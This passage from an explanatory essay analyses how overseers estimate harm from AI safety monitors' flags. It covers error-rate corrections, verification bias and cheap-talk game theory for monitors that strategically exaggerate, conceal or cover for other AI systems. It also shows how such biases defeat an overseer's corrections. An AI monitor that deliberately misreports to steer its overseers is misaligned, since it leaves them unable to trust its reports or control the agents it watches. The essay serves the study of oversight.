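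The estimate is also sensitive to small errors in the false-alarm rate. If that rate were 5.5 per cent instead of 5, the same 6 per cent of flags would imply a true rate of only 0.6 per cent. At 6 per cent it would imply no harm, and above that the formula gives a negative number. The overseer therefore has to know the false-alarm rate very precisely, which takes a lot of labelled harmless cases.

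Edwards, Zivich and colleagues give an example from medicine in *The Rogan-Gladen estimator for outcome misclassification*. Twelve of 225 pregnant women (5.3 per cent) tested positive for HIV on a rapid test. Correcting for the test's errors lowers this to 2.4 per cent, with a standard error of 3.7 percentage points. Most of that uncertainty comes from the estimate of the test's specificity, which was based on only 32 women without HIV.

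This gets worse as the harm gets rarer. *Measuring the Prevalence of Policy Violating Content with ML Assisted Sampling* (2026) calculates that if 0.1 per cent of content breaks the rules and an AI labeller has a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, about half of its positive labels are false. If the error rates are known, the correction removes this bias exactly. *Counting the Uncounted* (2026), which used AI to search police crash reports for harm to pregnant women, concludes that when the prevalence is near one in a thousand, the corrected count is meaningless unless specificity is nearly perfect. It avoided the problem by applying the correction only within a preselected group of reports where such cases were far more common.

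### The correction applied to AI judges

Researchers have recently applied this method to AI judges, which grade other models' output. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, add confidence intervals that allow for error in both the judge's verdicts and the human labels used to measure the judge's accuracy. They simulated a judge that recognises 90 per cent of correct answers and 70 per cent of incorrect ones. With 1,000 verdicts and 200 human labels, the usual 95 per cent intervals computed from the judge's raw verdicts almost never contained the judged model's true accuracy. The corrected intervals contained it about 95 per cent of the time.

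They also work out how to divide the labelling effort. When both error rates are small, the best ratio of harmless to harmful cases is about (1/q − 1) times the square root of the ratio between the two error rates. For the monitor that flags 6 per cent of sessions, this is about 16 harmless cases for every harmful one. This helps an overseer who only wants a total, because labelled harmful cases are usually the hardest to find.

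Overseers could instead use the human labels to estimate the rate directly, without the judge. Lee and colleagues compared the two uses on Chatbot Arena, where people vote on which of two models gave the better answer, and found that none of seven AI judges was accurate enough to beat the direct estimate. By their formula, a judge with 95 per cent sensitivity and specificity improves on the direct estimate only if the true rate is between about 6 and 94 per cent. At a rate of 1.1 per cent, an overseer would get a more precise total by ignoring the flags and having people check a random sample of sessions.

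The trouble gets much worse as sensitivity plus specificity approaches one. At exactly one, the monitor flags harmful and harmless cases equally often, so the denominator, H − F, is zero and the flags carry no information about the total. Close to one, the correction divides one small, noisy number by another. *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) shows that the variance grows with 1/(H − F)². With sensitivity and specificity both at 60 per cent, the corrected intervals were about ten times as wide as those of the best alternatives. On real votes from Chatbot Arena, sensitivity plus specificity was only 1.14 to 1.46 for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-5.2, and the resulting intervals for a model's win rate were 0.76 to 0.96 wide on a scale from 0 to 1.

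The better alternatives start from the human labels. The tuned version of prediction-powered inference takes the average of those labels and adjusts it by how much the judge's average verdict differs between the unlabelled and labelled cases. The worse the judge, the smaller the adjustment, so a useless judge leaves the overseer no worse off than if she had used the human labels alone. On the same Arena data, its intervals were 0.27 to 0.30 wide.

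Researchers who have recently applied the correction vary in how far they trust the result. *On the limits and opportunities of AI reviewers* (2026) used an AI judge with a sensitivity of 87 per cent and a specificity of 97 per cent to estimate how often two reviewers of a scientific paper make similar points. *Validating the Comparison, Not Just the Scorer* (2026) corrected an AI rater's verdicts in two conditions of an experiment, but the interval for the difference ran from −15 to +20 percentage points, too wide to support any conclusion. *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?* (Ravikumar, 2026) corrected the rates at which four models recommended films that were not in a catalogue. Three of the four corrected rates were below zero, and the specificity used in the correction was estimated from three labelled cases.

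### Blackwell's comparison of experiments

The statistician David Blackwell worked out the general limit on such corrections. In his terms, an *experiment* is anything that produces a signal, such as a monitor's report, whose probabilities depend on the true state of the world. *Comparison of Experiments* (1951) uses a definition under which one experiment is more informative than another if a decision-maker can achieve with the first anything she could achieve with the second, however she values the possible outcomes. Blackwell connected this definition to a simpler, equivalent test of whether someone who sees only the first signal could produce the second from it by merging some values or adding random noise. If so, the second signal is a *garbling* of the first.

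QuantEcon's online economics lecture *Blackwell's Theorem on Comparing Experiments* has an example that carries over easily to monitors. Suppose half of all cases are harmful and a monitor has three possible reports. It reports a harmful case as alarming with probability 0.6, unclear with probability 0.3 and calm with probability 0.1. For a harmless case, the probabilities of alarming and calm are swapped. An alarming report then means an 86 per cent chance of harm, an unclear one 50 per cent and a calm one 14 per cent. Suppose the software around the monitor turns alarming reports into flags and calm ones into silence, and tosses a coin to choose between the two for unclear ones. A flag now means a 75 per cent chance of harm and silence 25 per cent. An overseer who acts only above 80 per cent would have acted on alarming reports, but she will never act on a flag. She can't recover the 86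 per cent from the flags, because garbling the reports only moves beliefs closer to the base rate.

The earlier results follow from this. A strictly increasing distortion of a score can be reversed, so the distorted score is as informative as the original. A flag is a garbling of the score, and a count of flags is a garbling of the individual flags.

Blackwell (1953) noted in *Equivalent Comparisons of Experiments* that when there are only two states, such as harmful and harmless, monitors can be compared by their two kinds of error, misses and false alarms. One monitor is more informative than another if it can match or beat the other's hit rate at every false-alarm rate, so that its ROC curve is nowhere lower. When two curves cross, as they often do, each monitor is better for some overseers, and a higher AUROC doesn't determine which one a particular overseer should choose.

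An overseer may know things that the monitor's report leaves out, such as which tools an agent had access to, and these can help her sort the flags. But Blackwell also proved that flags combined with independent evidence of this kind are never more useful than the original scores combined with the same evidence.

### Learning the bias from checked cases

So far we have assumed that the overseer knows H and F. In practice she estimates them from cases that someone has checked, and people mostly check the cases the monitor flagged. If they check only those, they will never find a miss, and the monitor's sensitivity will look like 100 per cent. Medical researchers call this *verification bias*. It arises in medicine because doctors mostly give the definitive test to patients whose first test was positive. Begg and Greenes proposed the standard correction in 1983.

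*Statistical methods to correct for verification bias in diagnostic studies are inadequate* (Cronin and Vickers, 2008) works through an imaginary cancer screening of 500 people. Most people with an abnormal scan have a biopsy, but few with a normal scan do.

| Scan | People | Biopsies | Cancers found | Cancers implied for the whole group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abnormal | 100 | 75 | 50 | 67 |
| Normal | 400 | 40 | 5 | 50 |

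Among the people who had a biopsy, the scan caught 50 of 55 cancers, an apparent sensitivity of 91 per cent. The correction scales each row up to its full group, as in the last column. By the corrected figures, the scan caught about 67 of 117 cancers, so its sensitivity falls to 57 per cent, while its specificity rises from 58 to 91 per cent. The raw figures make a test biased against raising alarms look biased toward raising them, and an overseer who relied on them might move her monitor's threshold in the wrong direction.

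When overseers check only some cases, they can still get an unbiased estimate of the share of flags that are real, as long as the decision to check a case depends only on the monitor's report, according to *Verification problems in diagnostic accuracy studies*, a review in a medical journal. If reviewers choose the flags that look suspicious to them, even this estimate will be biased. *Design-Based Validation Method of EHR Algorithms to Address Partial Verification Bias* (2026) simulated algorithms that search health records and found that checking a sample of negative cases with known sampling probabilities removed most of the bias in the other figures. Some of the bias returned when the chance of checking a case depended on its true status.

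Reports from outside the monitor are weaker evidence. *Accounting for Trust and Safety* (2026), a paper on content moderation, shows that they can only put a ceiling on the monitor's sensitivity. If a monitor has caught T harmful cases and outsiders have reported C harmful cases that it missed, its sensitivity is at most T/(T + C). With 90 catches and 10 reported misses, the ceiling is 90 per cent, but the true figure could be far lower. OpenAI's monitor of its internal agents caught everything that employees reported, so its ceiling is 100 per cent, which does not narrow the estimate. The ceiling can also be too low if T leaves out harmful cases that some other safeguard stopped.

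### When the checks find no misses

The overseer therefore has to check some cases where the monitor raised no alarm, but if harm is rare, a sample of reasonable size will contain few misses or none. Cronin and Vickers found that the standard correction is unreliable when there are so few. In their screening example, finding one missed cancer instead of two raises the corrected sensitivity from 77 to 87 per cent. One published study of a cervical cancer test reported a corrected sensitivity of 100 per cent, but finding a single missed case would have lowered it to 70 per cent.

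The problem is worse for a monitor. Suppose that confirmed flags make up 0.05 per cent of sessions, or 500 in a million. The overseer draws 3,000 silent sessions at random, and people check them and find no harm. If a share m of silent sessions were harmful, the chance of finding none would be (1 − m)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when m is about 0.1 per cent, so that is the 95 per cent upper bound on m. (When no harm is found, the bound is roughly 3 divided by the sample size.) At that bound, the monitor would have missed about 1,000 harmful sessions in a million and caught 500, a sensitivity of one third. The data are therefore consistent with any sensitivity from about one third to 100 per cent.

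To show that sensitivity is at least 90 per cent, she would need to check about 54,000 silent sessions and find none harmful. Even a monitor with a true sensitivity of 95 per cent would fail this test about three times in four, because a sample that large would probably contain at least one of its misses.

She can make the sample more efficient by searching where misses are likely. *Operationalizing content moderation "accuracy" in the Digital Services Act* (2023) uses a separate classifier to sort unflagged comments into groups, samples the groups at different rates and weights the results accordingly. If the monitor produces scores, she can sample heavily from the cases just below its threshold. This helps only if the misses are there. If an agent's explanation completely deceives the monitor, the session will get a low score and remain as hard to find as before.

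A second AI model could read the 54,000 sessions and pass the suspicious ones to human reviewers. With a false-alarm rate of 0.1 per cent, it would pass on only about 54 harmless sessions, few enough for people to check. But the reviewers would not see harm that both models overlook, and two language models may well overlook the same things. The overseer could also plant harmful sessions, much as METR did when it told a model to sabotage its tasks. This would give her as many harmful cases as she could create, but she would be measuring the monitor's sensitivity to planted harm, which may be easier to spot than real harm.

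### When the error rates change

Every correction so far applies numbers from labelled cases to new ones. The easiest difference to handle between the two sets is a change in the base rate of harm. Lee and colleagues show that the Rogan-Gladen estimate stays unbiased when harm becomes more or less common, provided that the judge's error rates on harmful and harmless cases stay the same. Several rival methods, including prediction-powered inference, become biased if the base rate differs between the labelled and new cases.

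The meaning of an individual score changes with the base rate. Suppose an overseer calibrates a monitor on a test set in which half of the sessions are harmful, then uses it where only 1 in 1,000 sessions is harmful. In the test set, a session with a calibrated score of 90 per cent had odds of 9 to 1 of being harmful. In use, she has to divide those odds by 999, which gives a probability of about 0.9 per cent, just short of a 1 per cent threshold. This correction is simple, but she has to know both base rates.

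A change in the error rates themselves is much harder to correct for. Ravikumar used an AI judge to check whether recommended items existed in a catalogue. The judge was wrong about 2 per cent of films, 8 per cent of local businesses and 22 per cent of toys. The bias in the recommending models' own confidence even changed direction. Their average confidence stayed between 67 and 86 per cent in every catalogue, while the share of recommendations that existed ranged from 39 to 99 per cent. All four models were underconfident about films and overconfident about toys, so an overseer who learned her correction on films would raise the scores for toys, which were already too high.

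Changing the agent can do the same damage as changing the subject. Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, had AI judges grade two models' answers to biology questions. One judge, Mistral Large, had a Youden's J of 0.38 on Qwen 2.5 7B's answers but only 0.09 on Gemma 3 12B's. Gemma was actually 4.8 percentage points more accurate, but the judge's raw verdicts put it 13 points behind. A Rogan-Gladen correction that used the same error rates for both models put it 33 points behind, with a confidence interval that excluded zero. Using separate error rates for each model removed this false certainty, but the interval then ran from −64 to +53 points. Prediction-powered inference with separate labels correctly put Gemma ahead but overstated its lead at 15 points.

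A company that replaces its coding agent every few months but keeps using the monitor's old error rates takes the same risk. Fiedler recommends estimating J separately for each model and comparing the results, but a shared correction can mislead even when this check finds no difference. On mathematics questions, the two values of J did not differ reliably, yet the shared correction produced a clear gap between models that were almost equally accurate.

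Drift in the false-alarm rate distorts estimates of total harm the most. The monitor in the earlier example flags 6 per cent of sessions when 1.1 per cent are harmful. If its false-alarm rate rises from 5 to 6 per cent, perhaps because a new agent writes stranger but harmless code, it will flag 7 per cent. The overseer's formula will then give an estimate of 2.2 per cent harmful, double the true rate. The overseer can't detect the error from the flag rate alone, because a real doubling of harm would also produce 7 per cent.

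She can tell the two apart by checking a random sample of flags. After a real doubling, about 30 per cent of flags would be correct, against 15 per cent if only the false-alarm rate had risen, and 200 flags are enough to see the difference. A fall in sensitivity is harder to test for, because the evidence is among the cases the monitor didn't flag.

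## What changes when the monitor has its own view of what false alarms cost?

An overseer who suspects that her monitor's error rates have drifted can measure them again. But new measurements don't help if the rates change in response to her corrections, as they may if the monitor deliberately biases its alarms to serve its own aims.

Crawford and Sobel (1982) studied this problem in *Strategic Information Transmission*. They modelled a well-informed sender who reports to a receiver, whose decision affects them both. If the two disagree about the best decision, the sender reveals only which of several ranges the truth falls in. The sender reveals more detail when their preferences are closer. Economists call this the Crawford–Sobel model, and it is the standard account of cheap talk.

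### A monitor that wants a stronger response

Suppose the monitor reads a session and measures its seriousness, θ, exactly, on a scale from 0 (harmless) to 1 (worst possible). All values of θ are equally likely. The overseer sees only the monitor's report and chooses a response, a, on the same scale, where 0 might mean doing nothing and 1 shutting the agent down. She wants the response to match the seriousness, so her loss is (a − θ)². The monitor's loss is (a − θ − b)², which is lowest when the response exceeds the seriousness by b. The value of b is common knowledge.

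The number b represents a disagreement between the overseer and the monitor about costs. Putting more weight on missed harm, relative to false alarms, calls for a stronger response to the same session. If b is 0.12 and a session's seriousness is 0.30, the best response is 0.30 under the overseer's weighting and 0.42 under the monitor's.

Because the losses are squared, the overseer does best by matching her response to the average seriousness of the sessions that lead to a given report. Neither loss depends directly on the report, so what the monitor writes affects its loss only by changing what the overseer does.

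### Why subtracting the bias fails

If the overseer takes reports at face value, the monitor reports the 0.30 session as 0.42 and gets the response that fits its own view of what false alarms cost. If she corrects for the known bias by subtracting 0.12 from every report, the monitor reports 0.54 and the response is still 0.42. If she subtracts 0.24, a report of 0.66 has the same effect. Whatever she subtracts, the monitor gains by adding 0.12 more than that. If the scale stops at 1, the more serious sessions will soon all be reported as 1, and she can no longer tell them apart.

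Economists look for an *equilibrium*, a way of reporting and a way of responding that are each the best reply to the other. Full reporting cannot be part of an equilibrium. If every level of seriousness had its own report, in any code the overseer could read, then for each session the monitor would do better to send the report for a session 0.12 more serious.

A monitor with a small enough bias can still report truthfully when sessions come in a few distinct levels. *Lecture 4* (Wolitzky, 2024), notes for a game theory course at MIT, gives an example with levels of 0, ¼, ½ and ¾ and a bias of 3/16. Reporting a harmless session truthfully leaves the response 3/16 below what the monitor wants. Exaggerating by one level overshoots by only 1/16, so the monitor exaggerates. If the bias were below 1/8, exaggerating would overshoot by more than the truth falls short, so the monitor would report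 truthfully. This protection exists because the monitor can't exaggerate by less than one level, and it disappears as the levels get closer together. An overseer can't create it by offering four labels if the sessions themselves vary smoothly.

### How much detail survives

Coarse reports limit exaggeration in a similar way, because the monitor can overstate a session only by moving it into a higher category. Suppose the reports divide the scale at boundaries t₀ = 0, t₁, t₂, …, t_N = 1. When the overseer learns only which interval a session is in, her best response is the interval's midpoint.

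Now take a session exactly on the boundary tᵢ. The monitor must be equally satisfied with the report for the interval below and the report for the interval above. If it preferred one of them, it would also use that report for sessions just across the boundary, and the boundary would move. Its ideal response, tᵢ + b, must therefore lie halfway between the two midpoints:

tᵢ + b = ½ [ (tᵢ₋₁ + tᵢ)/2 + (tᵢ + tᵢ₊₁)/2 ]

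Multiplying by four and rearranging gives

tᵢ₊₁ − tᵢ = (tᵢ − tᵢ₋₁) + 4b

So each interval is longer than the one below it by 4b. If the lowest has length L, the N intervals add up to NL + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal 1. Hasani Balyani, Mousavi Davoudi and colleagues (2026), in *Truthful AI Advisors*, who turned the model into a test for language models, write the solution as

L = (1 − 2bN(N − 1)) / N

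L has to be positive, so N intervals are possible only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than 1. Solving for the largest whole number that satisfies this gives

N_max = ⌈ −½ + ½√(1 + 2/b) ⌉

where the brackets mean rounding up. Two intervals require a bias below 1/4, three a bias below 1/12, and four a bias below 1/24.

With b = 0.12, there are at most two intervals. The lower one has length (1 − 0.48)/2 = 0.26 and the upper one has length 0.74. The overseer responds to "mild" with 0.13 and to "serious" with 0.63. For a session of exactly 0.26, the monitor prefers a response of 0.38, which is halfway between the overseer's two responses, as the boundary condition requires.

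The overseer's average loss equals the variance in seriousness that remains after she reads the report. An interval of length ℓ contributes ℓ³/12, so with a bias of 0.12 the total is (0.26³ + 0.74³)/12, or about 0.035. With no report it would be 1/12, or about 0.083. An unbiased monitor that could send only two reports would split the scale in the middle, leaving a loss of about 0.021. The remaining 0.014 of the biased monitor's loss comes from the boundary being away from the middle.

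| Bias b | Most intervals possible | Length of the top interval | Remaining variance | Share of the variance with no report |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 7 | 0.26 | 0.003 | 4% |
| 0.04 | 4 | 0.49 | 0.013 | 16% |
| 0.08 | 3 | 0.65 | 0.026 | 32% |
| 0.12 | 2 | 0.74 | 0.035 | 42% |
| 0.25 or more | 1 | 1 | 0.083 | 100% |

Even with a bias of 0.04, or 4% of the scale, the monitor gives the same report for every session in the more serious half.

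The reports stop carrying any information once b reaches 0.25. Suppose the monitor could set only the very mildest sessions apart. For a harmless session, an honest report leads to a response near 0, while the alternative report, which covers nearly everything else, leads to a response near 0.5. The monitor's preferred response is b, which is closer to 0 than to 0.5 only if b is less than 0.25. Above that, the monitor's preferred outcome is for even a harmless session to be treated as average, so the overseer learns nothing from its reports.

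No cleverer code gets around these limits. Sobel (2007), in *Cheap Talk*, a set of lecture slides, lays out the reason in steps. Take any two different responses that both occur in equilibrium, and find the session for which the monitor is indifferent between them. It will choose the weaker response for milder sessions only, and the stronger one for more serious sessions only. The overseer knows this, so her weaker response can't be above that session's seriousness and her stronger one can't be below it. But the monitor's ideal for that session, which is b higher than its seriousness, lies exactly halfway between the two. The responses must therefore be at least 2b apart, and only a limited number of them fit between 0 and 1. (Kono and Kandori (2021), in *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) "Strategic Information Transmission"*, found incorrect statements in the original proof that such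 equilibria exist, and supplied a correct one. The theorem itself stands.)

### Reports that nobody reads

The table gives the best case. Whenever an equilibrium with N intervals exists, so does one with any smaller number, including a *babbling* equilibrium, in which the reports carry no information. The monitor has no reason to make its reports informative if the overseer ignores them, and she is right to ignore uninformative reports. An overseer who has given up on her monitor's alarms could end up in this equilibrium even if the monitor's bias is small.

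Both the overseer and the monitor would prefer the equilibrium with the most intervals, at least before they know what the session holds. The monitor's average loss is the remaining variance plus b², as in *Communicating Bias* (Bhattacharjee, Ghosh and Shekhar, 2024), so vaguer reports increase its loss too.

There is also reason to expect that babbling won't last. An overseer who ignores the reports responds to every session with 0.5. With a bias of 0.12, the monitor's preferred response to a harmless session is only 0.12, so it would rather prove the session harmless and get a response of 0. With two intervals, the response to a harmless session is 0.13, which is so close to 0.12 that the monitor gains nothing by proving the session harmless. Wolitzky describes later work that uses this reasoning to select the equilibrium with the most intervals. One version of the argument assumes a small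 chance that the monitor is honest and a small chance that the overseer takes reports literally, along with some further conditions.

### Which cases get blurred

An alarm-prone monitor's reports are less precise about serious sessions than mild ones, because its intervals get longer as severity increases. With a bias of 0.12, sessions with severities of 0.3 and 1 get the same report. An overseer who has time to investigate only the worst tenth of her sessions can't identify them from the monitor's reports.

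For a reticent monitor, b is negative and the pattern reverses. When b is −0.12, the boundary between "mild" and "serious" is at 0.74. A report of "serious" is reliable and fairly precise, since exaggerating would work against the monitor's bias toward weak responses. But a report of "mild" covers everything from harmless sessions to ones about three quarters of the way up the scale.

In practice most sessions are harmless, which favours the reticent monitor. Suppose that nearly all sessions have a seriousness of exactly 0, and the rare harmful ones are spread evenly over the scale. If the monitor raises an alarm for every harmful session, the average response to an alarm is about one half, so an alarm-prone monitor still stops being informative at a bias of one quarter. For the very worst session, the response is 1 if a reticent monitor reports it and almost 0 otherwise. The monitor reports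 that session as long as its preferred response is above one half, so its reports stay informative until its bias is nearly 0.5. At a bias of 0.3, a strategic reticent monitor would therefore still give the overseer useful alarms, though only about the worst cases, while an equally biased alarm-prone monitor would give her no information.

### Why it doesn't help to know the bias

The overseer knows b and has already used it to work out that "serious" means anything above 0.26, and that 0.63 is therefore the right response. Over all sessions, her responses average 0.26 × 0.13 + 0.74 × 0.63 = 0.5, which is also the average seriousness, so she has no systematic error left to remove. She still lacks detail about how serious each session is, because the monitor never sent it.

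The overseer could refine the bunched scores described earlier by combining several prompts. A strategic monitor, however, might respond to a request for finer scores by giving every session a different score, with extra digits that are only noise. It could give serious sessions any scores between 0.26 and 1, as long as the differences between those scores revealed nothing more about seriousness. The overseer could detect this by checking a sample of sessions, because those scored 0.9 would be no worse on average than those scored 0.5. Counting how often each score occurs would not expose it.

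The monitor doesn't gain from the arrangement. At a bias of 0.12, its average loss is 0.035 + 0.014, or about 0.050. If it could commit to reporting truthfully and the overseer believed it, its loss would be only 0.014. But in any given session it would still do better to exaggerate, and the overseer knows this.

### Do the assumptions hold for an AI monitor?

The argument requires a monitor that favors some responses over others and anticipates how the overseer will read its reports. Training can create that preference, and so can instructions, for example if the vendor tells the monitor to escalate whenever in doubt. But a monitor that has no information about the overseer's correction, and that nobody retrains on its results, will keep exaggerating by the same amount, which she can subtract. The monitor could adapt if it learns how she uses its scores and reasons about that, if its developer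 retrains it on which reports led to action, or if the vendor adjusts its instructions when customers start to discount its alarms. Capable models do not necessarily adapt when they could. When Hasani Balyani and colleagues told such models about their bias and payoffs, the models mostly stated the true value plus the bias.

The monitor's preferences must also partly match the overseer's for its reports to be informative. In the model, the monitor prefers a stronger response than she does, but it still prefers stronger responses for worse sessions. Sobel points out that talk is useless if the sender's preferences don't vary with what it knows. A monitor that earned the same reward for every investigation, whatever the session contained, would have no reason to report harmless and dangerous sessions differently, so its reports would carry no information. If the developer instead rewards the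 monitor for catching harm but sets too small a penalty for false alarms, its reports still carry some information.

The assumption that misreporting carries no penalty seems doubtful for many AI monitors, since developers train language models to be accurate and honest. If that training works, it acts something like a penalty for false reports. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* adds such a penalty to the Crawford–Sobel model, and makes it grow with the distance between the report and the truth. As the penalty shrinks to zero, the outcome approaches the Crawford–Sobel equilibria, excluding babbling, where reports carry no information. A weak habit of honesty would therefore keep a monitor's reports informative without restoring the detail that the theory says is lost. Only a strong habit could restore it, and the strength of the habit has to be measured for each monitor.

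Cheap talk also assumes that the overseer can't check a report, but a monitor can quote the logs it reads as evidence. Sobel shows that if a sender with an upward bias can prove that the true value is at least as high as it is, the receiver learns the whole truth. A monitor with this bias will prove how bad the worst sessions are, because that gets the strongest response. The overseer then infers that a session without proof is not among the worst, so the monitor gains by proving how bad the next worst are as well, and so on down the scale.

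The same evidence helps much less with a reticent monitor, which would rather leave out proof that a session is serious. Overseers could treat missing proof as a sign of concealment if the monitor were able to prove that a session is no worse than it reports, but it is hard to prove from a log that nothing else went wrong. Demanding evidence should therefore work better against exaggeration than against concealment. Even against exaggeration, the evidence has to be real proof, because when Yang and colleagues required monitors to quote evidence, the monitors only raised more false alarms.

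Finally, neither party in the theory can commit in advance. The overseer responds to each report in whatever way seems best to her once she has read it. Wolitzky notes that more outcomes become possible if the receiver can bind herself to a rule, or if the sender can bind itself to a way of reporting. Overseers of AI systems are unusually well placed to commit, since they can write their response rule into software. A monitor whose weights and instructions stay fixed is also committed in a sense, because the overseer can test how it reports before she relies on it. The theory applies most strongly to a monitor that can tell when a report will have consequences and adjust to that, or to one that its developer keeps updating. The theory also covers only one monitor and one dimension of seriousness, and the limits on communication can be looser with several of either.

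### When the overseer is unsure about the bias

An overseer may not know whether her monitor is biased. Investors face the same problem with financial analysts, some of whom want to inform their readers while others want to push a stock. Morgan and Stocken (2003), in *An Analysis of Stock Recommendations*, found that any doubt about an analyst's incentives makes full disclosure impossible, even for an analyst who only wants to inform investors. There are then equilibria in which analysts report only broad categories, much like the ratings that brokerages publish. An honest analyst can credibly pass on bad news under certain conditions, but can never credibly pass on good news, because a dishonest analyst would say the same.

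An overseer who suspects that her monitor is alarm-prone learns less from an alarm. A simple model by Stephen Morris gives an idea of how much less. A session is either harmful or harmless, with equal probability, and the monitor's evidence is correct 90 per cent of the time. An unbiased monitor flags a session when its evidence indicates harm, and a biased one always flags. If the overseer were sure that the monitor was unbiased, the chance of harm after a flag would be 90 per cent. If she thinks there is a 20 per cent chance that it is biased, the figure falls to 77 per cent, and if she thinks there is a 50 per cent chance, it falls to 63 per cent. When the monitor is silent, the chance of harm is 10 per cent in every case, because only an unbiased monitor is ever silent.

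Because some monitors are biased, an overseer gives less weight to flags from unbiased ones too. If she needs at least an 80 per cent chance of harm before she shuts an agent down, a 20 per cent suspicion that the monitor is biased is enough to stop her from acting on a single flag, even when the monitor is unbiased.

### Reputation

If the overseer later finds out what each session really contained, the monitor can build up a record. Joel Sobel, one of the two economists behind the original model, studied this kind of record-building in 1985. As Morris (1997) summarises in an early draft, an adviser whose interests conflict with the decision-maker's will sometimes tell the truth to gain her trust, and at other times exploit that trust by lying. A good record can therefore come from an honest monitor or from a biased one that is gaining trust to exploit later, so an overseer who relaxes because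 of it may be giving a biased monitor the chance to mislead her.

That work assumed that a good adviser tells the truth. Morris (2001), in *Political Correctness*, dropped the assumption and found that the good adviser may have a reason to lie as well. In his example, a social scientist who is not racist concludes that an anti-racist policy is a mistake. Racists also oppose the policy, so if she says what she thinks, the policy-maker will think she is more likely to be racist and give less weight to her other advice. She might keep quiet about this policy only so that her honest advice on other matters has an effect.

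In Morris's model, the adviser reports twice, and the decision-maker learns the truth after the first decision. The adviser may be biased, but only toward raising the alarm. Her first report affects her reputation as well as the first decision. A biased adviser raises the alarm more often than a good one, so any alarm makes her seem more likely to be biased, even if it proves correct.

We can use the monitor from the last example to see how strong this effect is. Suppose a biased monitor would flag everything, and the overseer starts out 80 per cent confident that this monitor is unbiased.

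| Report | What the session turns out to be | Overseer's confidence that the monitor is unbiased |
|---|---|---|
| Flag | Harmful | 78% |
| Flag | Harmless | 29% |
| Silence | Harmless | 100% |
| Silence | Harmful | 100% |

A correct alarm slightly lowers the overseer's trust in the monitor, and a missed attack makes her trust it completely. She is applying Bayes' theorem correctly, because under these assumptions a monitor that stays silent cannot be alarm-prone.

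An unbiased monitor that sees evidence of harm has to weigh the risk of seeming biased against the damage of staying silent now. By Morris's formulas, the monitor in the table will report honestly unless it gives later decisions more than about 42 times the weight of the present one. A monitor that reads thousands of sessions a day could easily exceed that threshold in any single session. Beyond that point, an unbiased monitor can't be honest all the time. If it holds back some of its flags, those it does raise become less informative about harm relative to bias. The overseer then discounts them more, so the monitor loses less by holding back the next one. Morris proved that when the future matters enough, the first report conveys no information, because the good adviser is trying to distinguish herself from the biased one.

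The effect of a longer relationship is less clear. A monitor that reported honestly for long enough would earn trust anyway, but a patient monitor would also lose little by telling a few lies to earn it sooner. Morris has no general answer, but gives an example in which a good adviser conveys no information even when extremely patient.

The bias an overseer suspects determines which way an honest monitor has reason to misreport. If she worries about needless alarms, the monitor has a reason to under-report to avoid looking biased. If she worries that it is covering for other AI systems, it has a reason to raise alarms it doesn't believe in. When a biased monitor could lean either way and only two reports are possible, Morris finds that honest reporting can survive, since neither report points clearly to bias.

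A monitor may also hold back to avoid looking inaccurate. Morris gives the example of an investment adviser who hears good things about a crazy-sounding scheme. Poorly informed advisers hear such things more often, so passing on the tip makes her look like one of them. He finds that this motive matters only when the report would be very surprising. If one session in a thousand is harmful, every alarm is surprising. Suppose two monitors each catch 95 per cent of harmful sessions, but one flags 5 per cent of harmless sessions and the other flags 1 per cent. The worse monitor flags about 5.1 per cent of all sessions and the better one about 1.1 per cent, so a single flag, before anyone checks it, makes the odds that this is the worse monitor almost five times as high.

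Keeping track of the monitor's record still has two benefits, according to Morris. A biased adviser exaggerates less when her reputation is at stake, and the decision-maker gradually learns whom to trust. Either benefit could be larger or smaller than the harm from the honest adviser's self-censorship. When the first decision matters more than the later one, honest reporting is possible and keeping track is worthwhile. Perfect evidence also gives the adviser a reason to be honest, because the decision-maker can treat any wrong report as proof of bad faith. So does being able to show afterwards what she saw. An overseer would come close to meeting this last condition by grading her monitor on whether its flags were reasonable given the log, and not on how often it flags or how the session turned out.

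Whether today's AI monitors have reputational motives is an open question. A monitor that reads each session in a fresh conversation has no memory of its standing with the overseer. Developers could still unintentionally train monitors to protect their standing if they keep retraining or replacing those that flag a lot. The AI judges in *Context Over Content* were lenient whichever consequence they were told about, so their leniency doesn't settle the question.

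### Can it hurt to disclose the bias?

The overseer could simply ask the monitor how biased it is. Bhattacharjee and colleagues analysed a sender that has one of two possible biases, both in the same direction, and describes its bias before it learns the state of the world. With only one sender, they found no pure-strategy equilibrium in which it answers truthfully and its later reports are useful. The more biased type gains by pretending to be the less biased one. By their formulas, a monitor with a bias of 0.12 that convinces the overseer its bias is only 0.05 cuts its average loss from 0.050 to 0.027, because she then trusts its reports more and reads them in finer detail. She could try to reward a monitor that admits to the greater bias by reading its later reports more favourably, but any reward large enough to work would tempt the less biased type to confess falsely. She can get truthful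 answers from two senders who compete for the job.

Even if some authority reliably discloses the monitor's bias, the overseer may end up worse off. *When Mandatory Disclosure Hurts* (Madarasz and Li, 2008) found many cases in which the expert and the decision-maker both do better when the expert's bias stays hidden. In some of them, disclosure prevents any meaningful communication. *To Disclose or Not to Disclose* (Li) studied an expert whose bias might go in either direction, and found that disclosure never benefits the decision-maker or the expert.

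Suppose a monitor is biased toward a response that is either 0.3 too strong or 0.3 too weak, with equal probability. Both biases exceed one quarter, so if the overseer knows which one the monitor has, she learns nothing from its reports and her remaining variance is 0.083.

If the overseer doesn't know which way the monitor is biased, two reports, "serious" and "mild", can still be informative. The alarm-prone type reports "serious" for every session above 0.2, and the reticent type only for those above 0.8. Sessions reported as "serious" then average 0.66, and those reported as "mild" average 0.34. Neither type gains by switching reports. For example, the alarm-prone type's ideal response to a harmless session is 0.3, which is much closer to 0.34 than to 0.66. The remaining variance falls to 0.058.

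An alarm-prone monitor is deterred from raising false alarms when the overseer thinks it might be reticent. She takes its alarms seriously because they might have come from a monitor that rarely raises one, so her response to a false alarm is stronger than even the alarm-prone type would like. Once she knows that the monitor is alarm-prone, she discounts its alarms, and it can raise false ones without provoking such a strong response.

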